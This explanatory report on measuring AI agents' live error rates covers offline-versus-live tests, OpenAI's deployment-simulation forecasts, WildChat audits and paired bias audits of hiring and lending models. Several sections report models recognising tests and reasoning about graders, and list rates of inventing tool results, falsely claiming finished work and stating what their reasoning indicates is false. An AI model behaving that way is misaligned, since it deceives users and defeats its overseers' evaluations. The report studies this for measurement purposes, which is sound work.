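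T-Tech found that an offline measure of helpfulness favoured the worse of two versions of its agent. A model grader rated the version trained to imitate the style of human employees as more helpful in 74% of the comparisons that weren't ties. With real customers, that version closed 78.6% of conversations without an employee, against 84.4% for the version without this training. Experts also found more critical errors in its conversations (2.8% against 0.9%). Another offline measure, the rate of unsupported or rule-breaking answers, agreed with the live results, at 23.5% for the version trained to imitate employees and 8.6% for the other.

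### When errors and satisfaction move apart

T-Tech's main test is unusually informative because it measured errors as well as customer signals. For eight days, the company randomly assigned customers to the new agent or an older bot that followed 20 fixed scenarios. Experts reviewed a random sample from each group without knowing which system had handled it. An error counted only if at least three of five reviewers chose the same category.

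| Measure | Older bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Self-service rate | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Customer requests for a person | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Average satisfaction rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Negative ratings | 18.8% | 20.4% |

Errors fell by almost two thirds, but satisfaction did not rise, and the small declines in the ratings could be chance. Repeat contacts fell by much less than the error rate, and requests for a person did not change. An operator that tracked only satisfaction would have missed the improvement in errors. Most of that improvement came from fewer actions unrelated to what the customer needed (17.1% to 1.5%). Irrelevant advice became slightly more common, though that could also be chance.

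In August 2024, Taobao's owner, Alibaba, randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers either to supervise an agent on standard chats or to handle all chats themselves. Wang and colleagues found that the agent shortened conversations and had little effect on repeat contacts, but substantially lowered ratings on the chats it was allowed to attempt. The agent may have solved about as many problems, but in a way that customers liked less. Ratings may have fallen partly because Alibaba was replacing human service, whereas Nubank and T-Tech were replacing more limited automated systems. Alibaba's 2024 agent was also much weaker than current ones.

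A newer model can also lower user satisfaction. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) reports that in live tests of coding agents, satisfaction rose by 5.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7, then fell by 7.8% when GPT-5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4. Differences in users' ratings did not always match the models' benchmark results.

The self-service rate, the share of conversations closed without an employee, is also a poor substitute for an error rate. In an earlier T-Tech trial with 19,118 customers, the rate was 85.2% for an agent built on GPT-5.5 and 84.4% for T-Tech's own final version, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet in offline tests, the grader had flagged 17.5% of the GPT-5.5 agent's written answers as unsupported or against the rules, compared with 8.6% for T-Tech's version.

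## Why test scores and live error rates differ

An agent can fail 20% of its simulated cases before release and then get only 2% of real conversations wrong, or the reverse. The two rates can differ for six reasons, which push the test's error rate in different directions:

| Difference between test and live service | Effect on the error rate in the test |
|---|---|
| The test cases are not typical | Too high if testers chose hard cases, too low if they chose easy ones |
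| Simulated customers behave unlike real ones | Usually too low, because they explain themselves more clearly |
| Tools and records differ | Too low if the test tools never fail, too high if the test leaves out live safeguards |
| Policies or traffic change after the test | Either, but too low if developers tuned the agent to the old ones |
| The model recognises the test | Usually too low, because the model may behave better |
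| Testers and live reviewers define errors differently | Too high if the testers' definition is stricter, too low if it is looser |

These effects can cancel out, so a test score that matches the live error rate doesn't prove that the test resembles live service.

### Unrepresentative cases

Even if an agent handles each kind of case equally well in the test and in live service, its overall error rate depends on how common each kind is:

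error rate = sum over all kinds of case of (share of cases × error rate for that kind).

Suppose the shop's agent gets 1% of simple requests and 21% of complicated ones wrong. If 95% of the test requests are complicated, its error rate on the test is 20%. If 5% of real requests are complicated, its live error rate is 2%.

Testers often choose hard cases because good models pass nearly all the easy ones. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" come from real ChatGPT conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, compares results on these prompts with live rates. GPT-5.4 broke the harassment rules in 21.0% of its responses to the challenging prompts but in only 63.4 of every 100,000 live responses, a rate about 330 times lower. The test missed the problem of extremist content,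 giving a rate of 0.0% when the live rate was 4.6 per 100,000.

### Simulated customers and test tools

Real customers often leave out details that a tester would include. MIT Sloan describes a study in which researchers asked 1,000 adults to write their own requests for spending and investing advice from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini. The advice improved when the researchers used more structured prompts. A test with clearly worded requests will therefore probably underestimate the error rate. This evidence is indirect because the study examined how people ask for advice, not how simulated customers differ from real ones. Nubank compared simulated and real conversations more directly, but for only four versions of its agent. A simulated customer can also make the agent look worse than it is if its instructions leave out a detail that a real customer would supply.

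If tools never fail in a test, the test misses the errors that agents make when live tools fail. But a test can also leave out software that protects real users. OpenAI runs its challenging-prompt tests without the safeguards it uses in live service, some of which block unsafe answers before users see them.

### Policies and traffic that change

If the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days in December but keeps using its old test, an agent that still applies the 30-day rule will pass the test and wrongly refuse real customers, while an agent that applies the new rule will fail it.

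Customers' requests can also change while the agent stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in users' requests were probably not the only cause. One month's live error rate can therefore be a poor guide to the next month's, even without a new model.

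### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real customers. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real traffic. GPT-5.2 labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records in every group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Typical giveaways were exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

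That result shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise tests when asked, but not that it does so unprompted. The researchers therefore also searched the reasoning the model wrote while working. In alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception, the model explicitly mentioned being in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned more broadly about how someone might check or grade its work in 62% to 76% of these tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

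These figures don't measure how much recognising a test lowers the error rate. The tests were coding tasks, exam questions and alignment scenarios, and simulated customer service could be harder or easier to recognise as a test.

### Forecasting live rates by replaying conversations

Deployment simulation reduces several of these differences by using real conversations as test cases. Williams and colleagues used it as follows:

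1. They drew a random sample of conversations with a model already in service and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model wrote the next response, in an environment similar to the live one.
3. An automated audit searched the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response for every kind of misbehaviour on a fixed list. The share it flagged was the forecast.
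5. After the new model's release, the same grader labelled its live responses, and the researchers compared the two rates.

The replayed conversations contain few signs that they are tests. On all three measures, GPT-5.2's rate of test recognition in these conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in live conversations.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It lists 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. It fixed its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before any team member had looked at the live results.

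The simulation was good at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. When the live rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. However, three of the prompts' six misses involved extremist content, for which they produced no violations and so predicted no change. Without extremist content, the gap is smaller, with the simulation correct in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of at least this size.

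The forecast and live rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by their ratios. Some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, so any forecast that gets the common and rare kinds roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's live rates.

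Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this no-change forecast, but it didn't. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N,

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of live responses and K is the number that the grader flagged. A lower score is better. The simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It won for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and for 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Some of the results, per 100,000 responses, were:

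| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished when it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

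The no-change forecast is hard to beat when most rates stay similar, but it can never predict a change. The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, which an operator would want to know before switching models. The simulation did worse than the no-change forecast overall, but it would have done better if the false-statement forecasts in the table's third row were excluded.

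### Environment errors and conversation-mix errors

The simulation's largest miss was for "calculator hacking", the behaviour in the table's last row. The live rate of 35.2 per 100,000 was about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Either the replay environment differed from live service, or GPT-5.4's users brought different conversations from GPT-5.2's. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations, which gives three rates:

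- A: GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast
- B: GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations
- C: GPT-5.4 in live service

The total miss is then

C ÷ A = (B ÷ A) × (C ÷ B).

Error rates A and B come from the same environment but different conversations, so B ÷ A measures how much the conversation mix changes the error rate. B and C come from the same model and conversation mix but different environments, so C ÷ B measures how much the environment changes it.

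With a perfect environment, the largest miss for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. The conversation mix can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold miss, and the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was generating the replayed responses with different software from the live service, which they have since corrected. If so, much of the error came from an engineering fault and not from a limit of the method. The two errors can also offset each other, as when the environment halves a rate and the conversation mix doubles it, so an accurate forecast may be partly luck.

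### What the forecasts leave out

The "live rates" are based on the grader's labels, not on errors that people confirmed. If the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, misses half of the invented tool results in both the replay and the live traffic, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are half the true rate. The comparison therefore tests how well the simulation predicts what the grader will flag.

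Williams and colleagues also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Most operators' agents run on enterprise products or APIs, so the published accuracy figures don't cover them. An operator could replay its own logs instead, but it would have to reproduce the tools its agent uses. The shop, for example, can't let an unreleased agent issue real refunds during a replay.

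A possible solution is to have a second language model supply plausible tool results. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. They gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly in 49.5% of cases, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulation had none of these aids. Rates of misbehaviour were also similar in the simulated and real runs. The shop could similarly give the second model a copy of its order database from the time of each conversation.

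The replay covers only one response, so it can't show how an error develops after the customer reacts. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts for ChatGPT. It may improve them for a customer-service agent, which often has to ask several questions before it acts.

OpenAI has since used the method for newer models. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and got rates within a median factor of 1.2 of the live ones. That suggests the simulated environment is realistic, but it doesn't test whether the method can forecast a new model's rates. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

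### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside auditors can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let their chats be published. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models respond to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with the rates in live use.

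For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were within about threefold of the live rates on average. Individual forecasts could be much further off, and the range that contained 95% of them extended to a factor of 11. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations had an average error of 1.75-fold, compared with 2.44-fold for forecasts from WildChat.

Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in estimates from WildChat were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour tied to tools and longer tasks, such as misreporting a tool's result, than for the other kinds. A few very large errors probably dominate that figure, because the average error over all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six, was only 3.6-fold. WildChat contains little tool use and few long tasks. In the sample, about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages,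 and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

An auditor can therefore use WildChat to learn roughly which conversational failures are common, without a developer's private data. Outsiders rarely have access to the model's reasoning, but forecasts made without it were only modestly worse on average. The average error for misalignment rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, though forecasts of how often a model conceals uncertainty became about three times worse. WildChat is less useful for choosing between two similar models. Williams and colleagues found that it correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

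Auditors can also give different developers' models the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any misaligned response. Eleven of the models had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically. OpenAI's grader may favour OpenAI's models, and replacing it with o3 doesn't rule that out, because o3 is also an OpenAI model. WildChat would be of little help to an auditor of the shop's refund agent, because it contains none of the shop's orders, policies or tools.

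### How question choice and definitions produce headlines

In September 2026, two studies of consumer chatbots led to reports that the chatbots were wrong more often than right. Both studies tested general products such as ChatGPT, not agents with access to a shop's or bank's records.

In the Tech.co article *Study*, Cawley (2026) describes AI models as "wrong 86% of the time when it comes to shopping". The figure comes from Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence and so stands to gain if shoppers distrust chatbots. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), Product.ai put 220 questions to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each. It found a repeatable conflict over an easily checked detail for 86% of the questions.

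The 86% is therefore the share of questions that produced a conflict, not the share of answers that were wrong, and a conflict between two answers doesn't make both wrong. If each of the eight versions persistently gave a deviant detail on 22% of questions, independently of the others, 86% of questions would show a conflict (1 − 0.78⁸). The measure can also miss errors, since several chatbots may give the same wrong detail. Product.ai's direct check of 913 prices is more informative. It found that 85% matched the current listing and the other 15% were wrong by a median of $300. Those errors are a serious problem for shoppers, but a 15% error rate is far lower than 86%.

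The financial study, Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), reports mistakes in 57% of answers. Saturn sells AI software to financial advice firms, whose services compete with free chatbots. Saturn also has a view on policy, since it asks in the study's summary whether rules for language models could replace "excessive regulation".

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a test in which Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The average pass rate, which excludes one retired model, was 43%. Under this standard, a model that had an independent 90% chance of including each of eight required items would also pass only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

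At least 55% of the failures were incomplete answers, while 6.1% involved invented rules and 2.3% outdated guidance. If these shares apply to the overall 57% failure rate, about 3.5% of all answers contained an invented rule. Omissions can do harm, for example by causing a customer to miss a tax deadline, but the 57% combines them with much worse errors.

Error rates also depend on the choice of questions. The models failed 46% of Saturn's easiest questions and 88% of its hard ones, which combine several tax rules with precise figures. A different mix could have produced any overall error rate between those two. For its test of chatbots, the British consumer organisation Which? chose 15 common financial questions based on search trends. These are probably closer to what people ask, but 15 questions are too few for a precise error rate.

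Different definitions can reverse a comparison between models. An early version of Keeta's model passed more simulated cases than the competing model but also had more confirmed failures.

### Rare severe errors

A pass rate treats a refund that is $1 too high the same as one that is $5,000 too high. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark averages therefore hide how much a model's work varies and how bad its worst errors are.

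Researchers had ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write 20 scripts for a statistics competition from 2016. Each script had to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. Three scripts didn't run, and eight produced estimates about as accurate as those of mid-ranking human teams. Five failed badly, including two whose typical error exceeded 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome. The human experts' entries varied far less.

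The experiment supports the argument about variation but is weak evidence about how often agents make severe errors. It tested one model, which OpenAI has since superseded, on one task unrelated to customer service. With 5 severe failures in 20 scripts, the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. Perrett and colleagues also compare repeated attempts by one model with entries from teams that chose to compete.

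The largest errors were the easiest to catch. Any basic check would reject an estimate that is billions of standard deviations off, just as the shop's software can reject a refund larger than the order. Another script was typically off by about 3 standard deviations. That is still huge, since statisticians call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large, but a hurried reader might miss it.

The basic argument matters to operators whatever the exact rates. Suppose two agents each make 2,000 errors in the shop's 100,000 monthly conversations, an error rate of 2%. Agent A's errors cost $10 each, or $20,000 in total. Agent B makes 1,990 errors that cost $5 each and 10 that cost $5,000 each, or $59,950 in total, about three times as much. A test with 200 typical cases would have only a 2% chance of including any of B's severe errors, and a random sample of 1,000 live conversations would have about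 a 10% chance. The shop would be more likely to find them by searching its payment records for unusually large refunds.

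## Testing for bias by changing only who the person is

Suppose an employer's screening agent invites 40% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants to interview. The gap could come from bias or from differences in qualifications, and it's impossible to tell which from the two rates alone. A paired test can distinguish them by submitting the same application twice, changing only a personal attribute or a signal of it, such as the applicant's name, and checking whether the decision changes.

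Economists developed the method to study human employers, by sending out fictitious applications under different names. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, cite an experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. A test of an agent works in much the same way:

1. Testers collect or write base cases, such as résumés or loan applications, with no sign of the attribute they want to test.
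2. They make two or more versions of each case that differ only in that attribute. They can state it outright or signal it through a name, a dialect or an affiliation, such as membership of a society for Black engineers.
3. They submit each version separately, with the instructions the agent uses in live service. If the agent normally compares several people at once, they vary the order.
4. They repeat the runs, because the agent's answer may vary even when nothing changes.
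5. They subtract one group's acceptance rate or average score from the other's and calculate a confidence interval.

### A test with 500 résumé pairs

Suppose the employer submits 500 résumés, each once under a distinctively White name and once under a distinctively Black name:

| | Black name: interview | Black name: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White name: interview | 180 | 28 | 208 |
| White name: reject | 12 | 280 | 292 |
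| Total | 192 | 308 | 500 |

The agent accepts 41.6% of the White versions and 38.4% of the Black versions, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 40 pairs, out of 500, in which the two versions get different outcomes. The agent accepts only the White version in 28 of these pairs and only the Black version in 12, and (28 − 12) ÷ 500 = 3.2%.

If names made no difference, those 40 pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how unlikely the actual split would be:

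χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 15² ÷ 40 = 5.6,

where b and c are the numbers of changed pairs that favour each group. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap is

(b − c) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n,

where n is the number of pairs. Here it is 3.2 ± 2.5 points. If the employer had used different résumés for the two groups, the margin would have been ±6.1 points, and the same gap could easily have been chance.

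The number of changed pairs matters as well as the gap. If 116 pairs had favoured the White name and 100 the Black name, the gap would still be 3.2 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 31% of the time.

### Separating bias from random variation

Some audits report a flip rate, the share of pairs whose outcome changes (8% in the example). This figure is hard to interpret on its own. *Compared to What?*, a 2026 paper on this problem, reports that swapping the patient's gender changed a model's answers to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions, while paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%. A tester who tried only the gender swap might have mistaken general sensitivity to wording for gender bias.

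*Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical agents, recommends reporting every flip rate beside the rate at which the agent disagrees with itself on an unchanged case. It also shows why flip rates are a poor way to detect bias. If the agent accepts a case with probability p₁ under one name and p₂ under the other, then

flip rate = average rate of self-disagreement + (p₁ − p₂)².

If the agent accepts with a probability of 60% for one identity and 50% for the other, two runs with the same identity give different decisions 49% of the time on average. The flip rate between identities is 50%, so a ten-point bias raises it by only one point. The difference in acceptance rates shows all ten points, because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

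In tests with more than two groups, random variation can also look like bias. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe making this error in an early draft of *AgentFairBench*. They compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two identical runs, and read the ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. But six random scores tend to spread wider than two, so the expected ratio is 2.25 even without bias, if the scores are normally distributed.

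Testing many groups and models also produces false alarms. Auditors who make 36 comparisons at the 5% significance level should expect about two to appear significant even if no bias exists, so careful auditors apply a stricter threshold.

### What names and other signals convey

Stating a person's race outright leaves no doubt about what information the model received. But *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) points out that developers train models to respond carefully to such labels, so an explicit label may produce a more guarded answer than an indirect signal would.

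Names are closer to what a real agent receives, but they convey more than race. When Morla and colleagues asked models what the names suggested, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and the social class they inferred varied with race. First names also go in and out of fashion, so they can suggest a person's age. A gap between two sets of names could therefore be partly due to class or age.

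Using many names for each group prevents a few unusual names from determining the result, but it doesn't remove class associations that most names in the group share. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) argue in *Monocultural Biases* that using 500 names for each combination of race and gender makes other explanations unlikely, but this limit still applies.

Keita and colleagues used a fuller set of signals, making 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés by varying names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions such as "people manager" for women and "technical lead" for men. Five models estimated a salary, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The estimates were higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. However, "technical lead" also describes a kind of work, so this gap isn't purely a response to gender. On 300 résumés with identical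 descriptions, three of four models still gave higher estimates for the male name, title and pronouns when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one of the four did when acting as a senior expert.

The choice of demographic signal can reverse a test's conclusion. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, earlier conversations and stated identity. Young and Matthews report that, across its 14.8 million prompts, signals for the same group have only partly overlapping effects, which can differ in direction as well as size. A test that changes only names may therefore miss unequal treatment based on dialect.

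### What the hiring audits found

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports the largest set of simple paired tests. It gave 14 models 24,024 pairs each, based on real job advertisements, and asked whether to invite the applicant to a phone screening. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of these results are not significant under a stricter threshold. Most newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, but GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. The evidence about newer models is fairly strong, but the supposed reversal since 2023 rests on a single older model.

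Bone and colleagues had ten open-weight models choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. One applicant stayed the same while the other appeared in eight versions that varied race, gender and age. The models tended to prefer Black, female and younger applicants. Age had the most consistent effect, lowering an older applicant's chance of selection by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers signalled age through the graduation date and left the rest of the profile unchanged, so older applicants may have seemed to take longer to achieve the same things. This could explain part of the gap.

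Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found much less. They tested four open-weight models on résumés for 14 jobs in India and found no significant difference in scores between surnames associated with legally protected castes and other surnames. A parallel test using 400 first names associated with five ethnic groups produced 29 significant differences, all in Nemotron-3-Ultra. That model gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. They also list striking individual cases, such as scores of 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". They selected these cases afterwards and found gaps in both directions, so the gaps may reflect random variation.

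Some employers may have one model summarise résumés and another score the summaries. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied this arrangement with 1,073 artificial résumés and names from eight groups. Four older models wrote nearly a million summaries, each with three factual sentences and one assessing the applicant's fit for the job. Changing the name had little effect on the facts but sometimes changed the assessment.

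Two models then scored applicants from 1 to 10. Some groups consistently scored higher than others when the models read the full résumés. When the models read only the assessment sentences, the differences between groups almost vanished, but individual scores became less stable, which group averages would not show. When GPT-4o-mini scored these sentences, changing the name moved the score by at least two points for 14.0% of the applications, compared with 5.4% for full résumés.

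Names don't cause all of this variation, though. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name altered the assessment's wording unusually strongly, rerunning the case with the same name also did. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using such reruns to find cases with unstable assessments for human review, which doesn't require data on applicants' ethnicity.

| Audit | Decision tested | Group favoured |
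|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Invitation to a phone screening | White and male names in the 2023 model; Black and female names, or neither, in newer ones |
| Bone and colleagues | Choice between two applicants | Usually Black, female and younger applicants |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Men |
| Roy and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | None in three models; some ethnic and gender groups in the fourth |
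| Nghiem and colleagues | Score based on one sentence of a summary | No clear group, but unstable individual scores |

The disagreement about women may come partly from the type of decision. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes an earlier study in which two models preferred female names when choosing among candidates but gave women lower salaries when judging candidates one at a time. An employer's agent could therefore favour women for interviews and still recommend paying them less.

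### How the test's design can change the result

Lukk tested whether the format of the question could explain such contradictions by having 14 models judge 600 appeals for financial help. The models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated one appeal at a time, but placed some minority groups lower when they ranked appeals side by side. When models divided $10,000 among appeals that differed only in the names, they usually split it equally. When the appeals also told different stories, which disguised the test, the racial gap grew from $36 to $121.

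In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They combined 12 base cases in each field with 40 names and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated cases from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four cases at a time. In some rankings, the four cases were identical apart from the name. In others, they also differed in quality, and each group appeared equally often at every quality level and position.

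The reversal didn't appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher, about half the advantage Lukk found, and the gap in yes-or-no decisions was only 0.2 percentage points.

Applicants' order in the list affected their rank about as much as their identity did. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. This difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that order matters more. Both effects are small, so the paper's title sounds more dramatic than its results.

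Roy and colleagues found much stronger order effects. For two of their four models, the better of two résumés won less than half the time when it came first. Their models favoured later résumés, while Vohra and Ravikiran's favoured the first, so an operator can't apply a standard correction for order and has to test its own agent with the order reversed.

One of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks shows how easily a test can produce a false finding of bias. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 rating points. But the schedule had accidentally given Black names to weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, while the ones with White names averaged 3.39. After the researchers accounted for this difference, the effect was −0.01.

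Models can also recognise some of these tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what a request had been for, the models identified 89% of the rankings with identical cases as bias tests, compared with 2% of the disguised rankings and almost none of the single applications. With a multiple-choice question, the figure for disguised rankings rose to 70%, but it was also 74% for rankings that contained no demographic comparison, so the question itself probably suggested the answer.

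A model that recognises the test isn't necessarily hiding a preference. The models tied every set of otherwise identical cases, including those that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Ties are reasonable when applications are equally strong, but they mean this format can't show how a model would treat applicants who differ in quality.

A reader of a single audit should therefore check whether its format matches the intended use. A side-by-side ranking is weak evidence about an agent that scores applicants one at a time. The reader should also check whether the testers varied the order, gave every group the same applications and reran unchanged cases. If an audit finds no bias, the reader needs to know the smallest bias it could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this by adding artificial bias to some rankings. They recovered an added gap of 0.50 almost exactly, but couldn't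 distinguish one of 0.10 from zero.

### When every employer rejects the same people

Audits usually examine one model at a time, but an applicant may apply to many employers. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If their decisions are independent, only about 0.1% of applicants are rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same model in the same way, that share rises to 50%. Applicants then find it harder to escape a modest bias by applying elsewhere. Human employers vary more. Earlier field experiments found that discrimination differed greatly between firms.

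Bone and colleagues measured this risk by running each choice between two applicants 20 times on each of ten models. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine models chose that applicant in fewer than half of the runs:

exclusion rate = applicants whom at least 9 of 10 models usually reject ÷ all applicants.

If each model independently had a 50% chance of usually rejecting an applicant, the rate would be about 1%. The actual rate was 5.6% for the models' base versions, which developers have trained only to predict text, and 17.3% for the finished versions, which they have also trained to follow instructions.

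To find out why the finished models agreed more, the researchers measured agreement on bias separately from agreement on everything else. For bias, they subtracted the selection rate for the young White male version of each applicant from the rate for each other version, and compared the resulting patterns across models. For everything else, they averaged each applicant's selection rate over all eight versions and compared those averages. The average correlation between models rose by 0.09 for bias and by 0.38 for everything else. The increase in agreement therefore came mainly from models that weighted qualifications similarly, which isn't a fault in itself.

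But identity still affected which applicants were excluded, with rates ranging from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight groups. The rates averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones with the same qualifications.

The 17.3% doesn't predict how often this would happen in the real job market. All ten models compared each applicant with the same competitor for the same job, so a weak applicant facing a strong one would rightly lose every time. Real applicants face different competitors, and employers give their agents different instructions. The gap between age groups is more informative, because the older and younger versions of the same applicant faced the same competitor.

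### Lending, medicine and customer service

The largest gaps outside hiring come from mortgage lending. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) made 8,373 pairs from real applications in neighbourhoods with large minority populations. Each pair contained the original application and a copy that kept the applicant's finances but replaced the neighbourhood's relative income and minority share with those of a mostly White area in the same region. Three of four models denied the originals significantly more often than the copies. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies.

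These figures probably overstate the bias in a typical lending system. The models were small and old, and the prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share outright. Real lenders had denied every application in the sample, so many of the applications may have been borderline cases where a small change could change the decision. The relative incomes of paired neighbourhoods could differ by up to 10%, which may have affected some decisions.

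The study's most useful finding for operators is that when a model denied both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-area one. This happened even with Mistral-7B, whose decisions barely differed between the two. An applicant given more reasons may have more to fix before reapplying, so testers should compare explanations as well as decisions.

In medicine, the results depend on which attribute is changed. Young and Matthews tested pain treatment with 17 models in 24 configurations, varying the patient's race and sex. None of their 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and differences in pain ratings were within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because the first of their two studies couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points between groups. The choice of model made a much larger difference.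 The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model.

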